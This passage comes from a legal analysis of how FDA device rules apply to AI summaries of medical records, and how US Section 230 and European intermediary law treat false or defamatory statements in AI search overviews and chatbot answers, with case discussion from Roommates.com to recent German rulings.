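| "X-ray shows pneumonia" | The X-ray image | Device |
| "Oxygen level falling since midnight" | A nurse's written note | Not a device |
| "Oxygen level falling since midnight" | Hourly oxygen readings | Device |

A model with access to the entire electronic record could use both the nurse's note and the hourly readings. To keep the product outside device regulation, its maker would probably have to block some of the data, even if using it would make the summary more accurate.

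None of this directly addresses the risk that the model leaves out page 41. FDA comes closest under Criterion 4, where it says recommendations should be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". If a second program used the summary to recommend an antibiotic, a missing allergy would clearly violate that advice. But when the summary is the final product, its input is the full record, which contains the allergy. The omission is in the output, which FDA's wording does not cover.

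Independent review is also harder for a summary than for a recommendation, because a clinician can't tell from links to the original pages what the model left out. If FDA applied Criterion 4 strictly, it would therefore exclude few summaries of long charts from regulation. But FDA includes patient summaries among its examples, which suggests a more lenient view in which access to the record may be enough. Under that view, a text-based summary for a non-urgent decision would probably not be a device, though FDA hasn't ruled on the question.

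### Should device law cover summaries?

Industry groups want FDA to stay within the limits Congress set. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency not to use the word "device" for software functions outside the statutory definition. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar legal argument in 2024, when he complained that FDA's earlier guidance departed from the statute.

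Software that is not a device may still have to follow other rules. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, notes in its *AI White Paper* (2025) that a different federal health office governs some decision support tools. There is also a practical argument for not regulating summaries as devices. Without a summary, a busy doctor may never reach an allergy listed on page 41 of a record, so a model that catches most allergies could make care safer even if it misses some.

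The argument for regulating summaries starts from the second kind of automation error FDA describes, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. If the summary omits the allergy, the doctor may prescribe amoxicillin-clavulanate even though the software recommended nothing. A rule based on whether software gives directives would miss this influence. A summary can also steer a doctor without omitting anything, for example by opening with an old psychiatric diagnosis and mentioning chest pain only in the last line.

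Device regulation could require the maker to produce evidence about such failures before selling the product. Without that requirement, hospitals have to do much of the testing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers examine AI tools closely but vendors don't always ensure their products keep working well. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are asking FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. That change would not cover a summary that falls outside the definition of a device.

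Industry has the stronger legal argument, because Congress expressly allowed unregulated software to analyze patient information. But the software may still be unsafe, because the exclusion relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, including omissions.

### Why recommendations to patients are different

The exclusion applies only to recommendations for health care professionals. FDA states that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is software that calculates an insulin dose from a diabetic person's meals, glucose level and planned activity. This software fails Criterion 3 because the user is a patient, and Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical.

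This follows from the wording of the statute, but it also has a practical reason. A doctor who sees amoxicillin-clavulanate on a list may know that it contains a penicillin and ask about allergies. A patient may not recognize the name or the danger, so a link to the prescribing guidelines would protect them less. FDA defines professionals by license, registration or certification, which is only a rough measure of that knowledge, since a social worker can qualify but a well-informed patient who has managed diabetes for thirty years does not.

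FDA has separate policies of not regulating some low-risk software that counts as a device, including certain symptom checkers. Its early draft guidance on decision support proposed similar treatment for some consumer tools, but Covington notes that neither the 2022 nor the 2026 guidance included that proposal. General wellness products have more freedom. The glucose-monitor company Dexcom told MedTech Dive that its generative AI feature, which gives users personalized wellness recommendations, did not need FDA review before release.

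### Chatbots and health assistants in 2026

The FDA asked for public advice on generative AI in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stressed that the paper changes no policy. The paper covers how much harm a wrong answer could do and how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

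Under this framework, software can be more or less directive, whereas it either meets or fails each of the four criteria. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that a conversation might begin with general information and become more directive as it continues. A patient could ask what pneumonia is, then describe a worsening cough, and finally ask whether to go to hospital. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, the agency would assess realistic conversations as a whole and wouldn't consider an instruction less directive because the chatbot added "talk to your doctor".

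Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which chatbots are devices. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under FDA's purview. This seems to conflict with FDA's position on recommendations to patients, since people ask chatbots what to do about their symptoms. The likely explanation is that device law depends on what the maker intends a product to do. If a patient asks a general chatbot whether to take some leftover amoxicillin, the company can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. A hospital app designed to advise pneumonia patients on their medicines could be a device even if it gave the same answer.

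Intended use is harder to determine for products between these two. Hardian Health considers the legal status unclear for OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions, because users can describe a particular patient and receive a single diagnosis. FDA has been more definite about chatbots that offer therapy, describing "AI therapists" in a paper for its advisory committee as a new kind of digital mental health medical device. The company Limbic provides cognitive behavioral therapy through an AI voice agent under an FDA pilot program that exempts participants from authorization before sale while they collect data.

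Few products that use language models have gone through ordinary FDA review. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical steps. That may be why the government doesn't count it as a generative AI device, though the spokesperson didn't discuss the product.

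Some patient advocates think FDA should pay less attention to how makers intend their products to be used. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Under that approach, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by leaving health out of its advertising, but regulators would need another way to decide when an ordinary conversation has become medical advice.

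## United States platform law: whose content is an AI answer?

Liability for a false statement online depends more on who provided the statement than on what software does with the information. Suppose the pneumonia patient recovers, and a relative posts a review on a doctor-rating website falsely claiming that the doctor gave him penicillin without checking for allergies. The doctor loses patients as a result. The doctor can sue the relative, but Section 230 will normally block a suit against the website or a search engine that links to the review. If the search engine's AI overview makes the same claim in a new sentence, it is much less clear whether Section 230 applies.

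### What Section 230 covers

The protection against being treated as a publisher or speaker covers only "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The words "in part" mean that a single statement can have two providers. If the rating website helped to create the false claim about the doctor, it can't avoid liability by pointing out that the relative helped too.

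Unlike the older rule for booksellers, this protection applies even when the website knows about the content. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a 2025 California case in which a website allegedly refused to remove accusations even though the user who posted them had agreed to their removal. The website was still immune.

A service also doesn't have to be passive to be immune. Goldman, a law professor, objects to judges who describe immune websites as "passively" permitting publication, since publishers choose what to publish. He also criticizes a Rhode Island federal court for making the opposite mistake when it refused immunity to a service that forwards anonymous tips to the police. The court reasoned in part that the service wasn't acting as a publisher because it didn't review or edit the tips. That reasoning would give a pure conduit less protection than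 an editor. Goldman points out that the statute expressly covers internet access providers, which are about as close to pure conduits as online businesses get.

### Neutral tools and material contribution

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, had to decide how much a website can shape what its users write before it becomes a co-creator. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to answer questions about characteristics such as their sex and sexual orientation, using menus that the company had written. According to *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026), the court held that a platform loses protection when it "materially contributes" to the content, and that Roommates.com had done so by requiring those answers. The site remained immune for what users wrote in a blank text box,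 because the box was a neutral tool.

A contribution is material if it helps to make the content illegal. The judges explained that a website can correct a user's spelling or trim a message for length and stay immune. But if a user writes that a named person "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes "not", the website is responsible for the resulting libel. A small edit can therefore matter more than a full rewrite. This test differs from the FDA's rules for medical data, which treated drawing a graph as more than carrying information even if every number stayed the same.

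### Ranking can be speech without being the platform's content

A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts each user sees without altering them, and most courts have held that the posts still come from someone else. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York applied Section 230 to algorithms that suggested content from Hamas. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) compares such suggestions with a newspaper editor's decision about where to place a story. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the gunman. The Fourth Circuit ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a similar New York decision, *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), in which the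 court warned that the opposite rule would expose platforms to effectively unlimited liability.

The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's "For You Page" had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died attempting the challenge. The judges considered the recommendation TikTok's own expression, so a claim based on it did not concern information from another provider. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided two months earlier.

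*Moody* concerned the First Amendment, not Section 230. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms remove, rank and label posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, concurring, questioned whether an algorithm still carries out a human editorial choice if AI decides which posts are hateful.

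A selection can be the platform's own speech under the First Amendment and still involve someone else's content under Section 230. *Anderson* assumes it can't be both. An anthology editor expresses a taste in poetry by choosing forty poems, and a law dictating the choice would restrict the editor's speech. But the editor didn't write the poems, so if one of them libels a neighbor, the libel came from the poet. Section 230 protects online publishers from claims based on other people's words. Because publishing involves selection, that protection would cover little if selecting those words made them the publisher's own.

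The Third Circuit's approach is more persuasive when the selection itself causes the harm. A search engine that put the doctor on a list headed "most dangerous doctors in town" would be making a claim that might not appear in any of the reviews. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court allowed a discrimination suit to proceed over software that allegedly used age and gender to decide who saw advertisements. The suit did not depend on the advertisements being unlawful, because the plaintiff objected to Facebook's decisions about who saw them. *Anderson* is harder because the girl's death involved both a dangerous video made by someone else and TikTok's decision to show it to a child.

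### Advertisements written with Meta's tools

Justice Gorsuch raised generative AI in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. He suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected by Section 230. He was drawing on the statute, which covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." His remark is not a precedent, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

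The most relevant rulings since then concern advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), scammers impersonated a prominent businessman in advertisements for fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's software determined what the finished advertisements looked like. A judge in the Northern District of California held that this raised a factual dispute about Meta's role, so Section 230 didn't end the case.

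Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court went further in *Bouck v. Meta* on March 24, 2026. Investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the judge's account of three Meta ad tools. Flexible Format chooses the layout and images, Dynamic Creative recombines the advertiser's own pictures and text, and Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to produce new text and images. The investors alleged that scammers had used these tools to run at least 86 versions of ads featuring one Bank of America strategist.

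Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced versions with that phrase but also added new lines, including one that promised steady weekly income from "our proven system". Seeborg acknowledged that the tool needed the user's inspiration, but considered the new language "still the creation of Meta".

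On the same day, he dismissed most of a related case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), under Section 230. Scammers had used the names and photographs of financial advisers to promote another stock. The advisers alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that Meta had helped to write them. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", meaning an allegation that Meta's tools helped the scammers. He allowed the advisers to amend their complaint.

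Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, think a generative tool should count as neutral too, because its output depends on the user's request and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. But the menus on Roommates.com also worked the same way for everyone, and a tool that treats all its users alike can still write the sentence that deceives people.

Baran and colleagues argue that Seeborg didn't need the word "creation" to refuse immunity, since he could have found only that Meta might have contributed materially. Calling Meta the creator could also expose it to direct claims, such as false advertising, that don't require proof of intent, but a claim that Meta aided a fraud requires proof that it knew about the fraud. Meta argued that it didn't know because software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg replied that Meta couldn't claim ignorance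 after choosing to give that job to software. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) finds this reasoning superficial because Seeborg didn't examine when a machine's processing amounts to knowledge.

On June 11, however, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal statute that bars many securities claims brought under state law. The investors had argued that Meta helped to write false statements that led people to buy shares, and that argument made theirs a securities case. In July another judge in the district dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. The March ruling shows how one judge interpreted Section 230, but no court found that Meta's tools had written the fraudulent advertisements.

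### Lawsuits over false AI answers

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is the suit that most resembles the doctor's. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI overviews falsely stated that it was being sued. According to PPC Land, one said that the state attorney general "has sued solar lending companies, including Wolf River Electric". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports Wolf River's allegation that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. The company says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, and it has estimated its total losses at $110 million to $210 million.

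Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge returned it to state court. The case has no reported ruling on Section 230. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google may have a better defense for the suggestion, because such suggestions partly reflect what other people have searched for.

OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, without relying on Section 230. ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme. In May 2025 a Georgia court held that, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, no reasonable person could have understood the output as stating actual facts. It also found no negligence or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests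 that OpenAI had good reason not to risk an unfavorable ruling on immunity when it could win under ordinary defamation law.

Google has had less success so far against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who alleges that its chatbots invented accusations against him, including sexual assault, and made up sources for them. On July 24, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and the opinion doesn't discuss Section 230. The judge distinguished *Walters* because the court in that case had evidence about the warnings and how the reader understood the answer, while she had to accept Starbuck's allegations at this stage.

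Some of those allegations may not survive scrutiny. Starbuck relies on a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The chatbot could have invented that figure too, and the judge held only that it might be correct. Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department are probably more useful to him, because all 22 statements in the suit came after them. If the letters identified those claims, they could help show that Google knew about the problem. Starbuck previously sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

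As of early August 2026, no court had reportedly granted or refused Section 230 immunity for the text of a chatbot's answer or an AI overview. Crowell & Moring still called the treatment of such features "an issue of first impression". *Bouck* comes closest, but it concerned advertisements that users had requested and then published. In *Ryan v. X Corp* (2024), the same district court held that a website could use AI to moderate posts without losing immunity, but that is also a different question because the posts came from users.

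### Is a summary new content or a longer search snippet?

Most published arguments favor treating AI answers as the company's own content. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law would not be a defense when ChatGPT creates illegal content. Baughman, who represents Starbuck, argues that people value generative AI because it produces new text. She adds that a false claim the model invented has no human author, so the victim would have no one to sue if the company were immune.

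This argument works well when the AI invents a claim, but less well when it summarizes one. A summary of the relative's review consists of new sentences, but the false accusation came from the relative, whom the doctor can sue. Under the material contribution test, new wording shouldn't matter unless it adds to what makes the statement unlawful.

The opposing argument starts from ordinary search results. In *Byrd v. Google* (2025), an Illinois court held that Google was not the publisher of articles that appeared when people searched for the plaintiff's name. Search engines have long displayed short extracts below their links, and an AI overview could be described as a longer extract drawn from several pages. The statute supports this argument because it lists software that can "digest," organize, or translate content. Congress evidently didn't think these functions would automatically disqualify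 a service.

But that list determines which services can claim immunity, not which statements the immunity covers. A newspaper's website can claim it for readers' comments but not for its own articles. An AI company also has to show that the particular information came from another provider, and it isn't enough that the model learned from other people's writing. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Baughman cites, observes that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have encountered, and they can still commit libel.

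A company might instead argue that the user provided the information by asking for it. GZERO Media quotes a commentator who would hold users responsible because the output depends "entirely" on their instructions. This makes sense if someone tells a chatbot to write a false accusation and supplies the details, but much less if a potential patient types only the doctor's name. The law professor Jess Miers told Brown that companies shouldn't be liable when users deliberately get around reasonable safeguards. Brown therefore opposes a 2023 Senate bill that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230 altogether.

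### Four versions of the review

Suppose the relative's review reads, "The doctor gave my father penicillin without checking for allergies." An AI overview could use it in several ways:

| Sentence in the overview | Source of the false claim | Likely treatment under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| One review states: "The doctor gave my father penicillin without checking for allergies." | The relative | Immune |
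| One reviewer claims that the doctor prescribed penicillin without asking about allergies. | The relative | Uncertain, but with a good argument for immunity |
| The doctor prescribes penicillin without checking for allergies. | Partly the search company | Probably not immune |
| The medical board disciplined the doctor for ignoring an allergy. | The search company | Almost certainly not immune |

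The verbatim extract is the easiest case for the search company to defend. Section 230 protection depends on who provided the information, so it shouldn't matter that a model regenerates the quotation, as long as the words match. But an exact quotation can still mislead. If the relative's next sentence was "At least, that's what I thought until I saw the chart", leaving it out would make a withdrawn accusation look current. The company could argue that it only trimmed for length, and the doctor could reply that the cut was like deleting the word "not".

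The two main approaches differ on whether Section 230 protects a faithful paraphrase. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 covers only text that a model reproduces verbatim, which would leave every paraphrase unprotected. The *Roommates.com* test would protect a faithful paraphrase because it adds nothing false. The second approach seems the better reading, since the text in *Bouck* contained new promises and the judge did not need to decide whether harmless rewording is protected. The Munich ruling against Google's AI overviews applied different law.

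Removing "one reviewer claims" makes one person's accusation the overview's own assertion, and changing "gave" to "prescribes" turns a single event into a habit. A model that condenses ten reviews into one sentence could easily make both changes. The search company would be responsible for them, even though the relative made the original accusation.

The invented disciplinary action is like Wolf River's allegation. If the cited pages described suits against other solar companies, most of Google's sentence could have been accurate, but the damaging words, "including Wolf River Electric", would still have been new. Baughman accepts that her argument against immunity is strongest when the plaintiff can prove that the false claim appeared nowhere before the model wrote it. The doctor would find that hard to prove, but Section 230 is a defense, so the company has the burden of showing that it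 applies. In practice, Google would probably have to identify a page that made the accusation.

A single page can also contain both protected and unprotected statements. In a 2025 Missouri case, a state senator reposted a false claim about a shooting suspect and added a comment. Goldman agrees with the court that Section 230 didn't protect the comment, because the senator wrote it. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses how X users can ask the chatbot Grok to check a post. X could be immune for the post and still be liable for a false statement in Grok's reply.

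Even if the defendant lost immunity, the doctor would still have to prove defamation, and a warning like the one in *Walters* might defeat the claim.

### Why product-design claims avoid the question

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid arguing about who provided a statement by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a speeding car sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, arguing that a feature displaying users' speed encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it concerned Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have changed the feature without reviewing anyone's messages.

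Chatbot cases have followed this approach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the companies later settled. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not raised Section 230, and took this as a sign that companies doubt the defense would work for chatbots.

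Calling something a design defect doesn't always get around Section 230. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a 2025 Delaware case against the three companies. The court looked past labels such as negligence and design defect and found that the plaintiff was really complaining about material another person had created. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports a similar argument from Meta, which had lost a trial in Los Angeles. Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. That argument is harder to make for a chatbot, because there may be no other person's content to point to.

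Design claims wouldn't suit every victim of a false AI answer. The doctor lost patients because people believed a false sentence, so a judge might see a design claim as defamation under another name. Product liability law also deals mainly with physical injury and property damage, and often doesn't cover lost business. A design claim would better suit a patient with a penicillin allergy who took amoxicillin-clavulanate after a chatbot described it as penicillin-free. The patient could argue that the company should have tested its product on common drug allergies, and the court might not have to decide whether the mistake began with the model or on someone else's website.

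## European platform law: neutral intermediary or author of the answer

Suppose the relative posts the false review of the doctor on a European website. The site isn't liable at first, but unlike an American site under Section 230, it has to act once it knows that the review is illegal. European Union law defines when an online service is exempt from liability, and national law determines who is liable otherwise. The main European rulings on AI overviews so far come from German courts, which applied mostly German law and disagreed with each other.

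### Three protected roles

The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation that has applied in full since February 2024, protects intermediaries in three roles, which it took almost unchanged from the E-Commerce Directive.

| Role | What the service does | Conditions for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Transmits users' information over a network or gives them access to one | It does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information |
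| Caching | Keeps temporary copies so that later transmissions are faster or safer | It does not change the information, follows the usual rules on access and updating, and promptly removes a copy on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
| Hosting | Stores information at a user's request | It does not know of the illegal content, or removes it promptly after finding out |

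An internet provider that carries the patient's sixty pages is a mere conduit, and a website that stores the relative's review is a host. Neither has a general duty to monitor what it carries or stores. But a court can still order an exempt service to stop or prevent a violation, so the exemption mainly protects against damages.

Search engines don't fit any of the three roles well. Google copies web pages into an index, which resembles caching, but it also selects and ranks them, which a mere conduit is not allowed to do. Hosting covers information that a user asks the service to store, and most website owners never asked Google to store anything. The Act's recitals list search engines among the services that may qualify and leave their classification to case-by-case assessment.

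The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that returns results "in any format", which Google could cite in defense of AI overviews. The recitals weaken that defense because they withhold protection from information that the provider itself supplies, so a company that runs an intermediary service can still be the author of some of the text on it.

### How active can a host be?

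The EU's Court of Justice developed its main test for hosts in *Google France* (2010). Louis Vuitton and other companies complained that Google let advertisers buy brand names as search keywords, in some cases to advertise imitations. The court borrowed the standard that recital 42 of the E-Commerce Directive sets for network operators, and held that Google could count as a host if its role was neutral in that sense. Taking payment and matching keywords to searches did not make its role active. But the court considered it relevant whether Google had helped draft the advertising text or choose the keywords, and in an AI overview Google's model writes the text.

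In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court added that eBay could lose its protection by helping sellers promote their offers or improve how they were presented. Even a neutral host could lose protection by ignoring facts from which a diligent business would have realized that an offer was illegal.

A strict reading of the eBay ruling might have removed protection from most large platforms, because recommendation software also promotes content. The court avoided that result in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), two copyright cases about a video site and a file-hosting service. It held that YouTube did not take an active role merely by indexing uploads, offering a search function and recommending videos. Those functions gave it no knowledge of, or control over, particular illegal videos. In Europe, as in most American courts, a platform can therefore rank other people's posts without becoming responsible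 for them.

In all three cases, a customer or user had supplied the material. The active-role test shows when a host has become too involved in someone else's content, but it is poorly suited to a sentence that no user wrote.

### What *Russmedia* changed

In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the hosting exemption does not cover some claims. An anonymous user of a Romanian classified-ads site had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. Removing it that quickly would normally satisfy the hosting rules.

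The woman relied instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The court held that the site's operator and the advertiser shared responsibility for her data, partly because the site's terms allowed the operator to use advertisements for its own commercial purposes. The operator therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless the person described had explicitly consented or another exception applied. The operator could not rely on the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

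How far this applies to AI overviews is uncertain. The advance checks concern sensitive data, such as data about someone's health or sex life. In 2019 the court had also held that a search engine has duties over sensitive data on linked pages only once the person concerned makes a request. A false claim that the doctor ignores allergies isn't sensitive data about the doctor, although the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Companies can't rely on the GDPR because it protects only individuals.

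### How Google linked two publishers to a scam

The most detailed European ruling on AI overviews is LG München I (2026), which a regional court in Munich issued on May 28 in case 26 O 869/26. The plaintiffs were a publishing house with twelve brands and a related company that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam").

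Searches for that combination on January 20 and 26 produced overviews that began with "Yes". One stated that the business was known for dubious practices, and the other that there were indications of scams. The overviews connected the publishers with unrelated companies and accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid being traced. They also included advice on how to respond. Their first cited source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers.

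The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

In court, Google argued that it only displayed third parties' information automatically in response to searches. It said the links made this clear to users, so it had not adopted the claims as its own. Google argued that it therefore had to act only if notified of an obvious violation, and that the complaint had not shown one. It also submitted reviews from rating sites in which customers complained of undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service.

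### Why the Munich court held Google directly liable

A German court can order someone to stop damaging another's reputation without finding them at fault. German courts distinguish a direct interferer, who causes the harm, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to harm that someone else causes. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers. It reasoned that people can't make sense of the internet without search engines and that their operators can't investigate every page. Operators therefore have to act only after they receive specific notice of an obvious violation.

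The Munich judges held that Google was a direct interferer because the overviews were its own content. Google's AI had answered the question in its own words, arranged the supposed features of the scam under headings and added advice. None of the linked pages was organized that way. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges wrote that, "above all", the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google had connected the publishers with the other companies. If Google had to act only when a violation was obvious, the publishers might have had no remedy, since they couldn't sue the source websites for claims those sites hadn't published.

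Google replied that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which some people read without turning to the article inside. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. The judges added that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if people had to check every link.

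The judges also distinguished the overviews from ordinary search results because nobody needs the overviews to use the internet. This is one of the weaker arguments, since a service can be unnecessary and still only carry information, but it explains why the judges saw less reason to give Google the lenient treatment search engines receive.

Autocomplete was a closer precedent. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google was responsible in principle for its search suggestions, because its own program produced them, but that it had to act only once it was notified of a violation. The Munich court thought an overview went further because it answers a question rather than suggesting one. The 2013 ruling still shows that a court can treat text as a company's own content without holding the company liable before it receives a complaint.

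The court classified the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law strongly protects. It gave that protection less weight here because an algorithm produced the opinion, which did not express anyone's conviction. The opinion also rested mainly on the alleged link to the other companies, which was untrue.

The publishers won an injunction that exposes Google to a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but they did not seek damages. They lost on two claims. The first, that they worked with a certain debt collector, appeared in one overview, but the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The second appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw.

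### Perfume imitations in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled for the search engine in case 52 O 62/26 eV. A perfume company objected to answers in AI overviews and in AI Mode, a feature that lets users ask follow-up questions. When users asked for "scent twins" of a branded perfume, the answers named makers of imitations and linked to their websites.

The company relied mainly on EU trademark law, under which it had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The court held that Google had only created a new format for search results. It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user would understand that the AI was summarizing third-party pages and would not expect Google to write its own content. The judges said the answers depended on which published information matched the question, and they found no sign that Google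 favored its advertisers.

Some overviews appeared below advertisements for imitations. The court followed *Google France* and held that Google does not itself use a trademark merely because its advertisers pay for such placements. The unfair-competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors. Google also earned nothing from the links inside the answers, and any benefit to the makers of imitations was only a side effect.

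### Do the two rulings conflict?

The outcomes differ mostly because the claims differ. A magazine that prints its own list of perfume imitations is the author of that list, but it doesn't necessarily use the brands to promote its own business. A court could reject a trademark claim against the magazine and still hold it liable for falsely calling one of the sellers a fraud.

Invented facts also mattered much more in Munich than in the perfume company's case. The perfume company objected to the brand names whatever their source, so its case didn't depend on Google having made anything up. It told the court expressly that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after learning of other people's violations.

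But the courts did disagree about whether an overview is Google's own statement. The Berlin judges wrote that Google does not adopt the content as its own, and that this would be true even if the answer did not cite its sources. The Munich judges found that, with a similar feature, Google was speaking for itself. The courts also disagreed about whether Google controls the content. The Berlin court's view that Google does not steer it is convincing if steering means favoring particular sellers, but less so if steering includes designing the system that selects the pages and composes the answer, since no website owner does that.

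The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could lead companies to restrict too much content. It also notes that a recent EU code of practice on AI-generated content does not assume that providers author everything their models produce. The worry about overblocking is reasonable, but the code is weak support for the Berlin approach because it concerns transparency and risk management, not liability for false accusations.

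### Would a faithful summary be Google's own content?

Part of the Munich judgment concerns claims that may have had a source, so a summary that matches its sources is not necessarily safe. Google said that customers had complained in online reviews about some of the practices described in the overviews. The court held that Google had still adopted those claims, because it had used them to formulate statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews. Since the statements damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were probably true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough.

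This reasoning would probably cover an overview that says "The doctor prescribes penicillin without checking for allergies", even if several reviews said the same. It is less clear that it would cover "One reviewer claims that the doctor prescribed penicillin without asking about allergies". That sentence is also a paraphrase, but it attributes the accusation to the reviewer without endorsing it. The doctor would also have someone else to pursue, so the court's concern about a missing remedy would be weaker. A verbatim quotation with the reviewer's name would be safer still.

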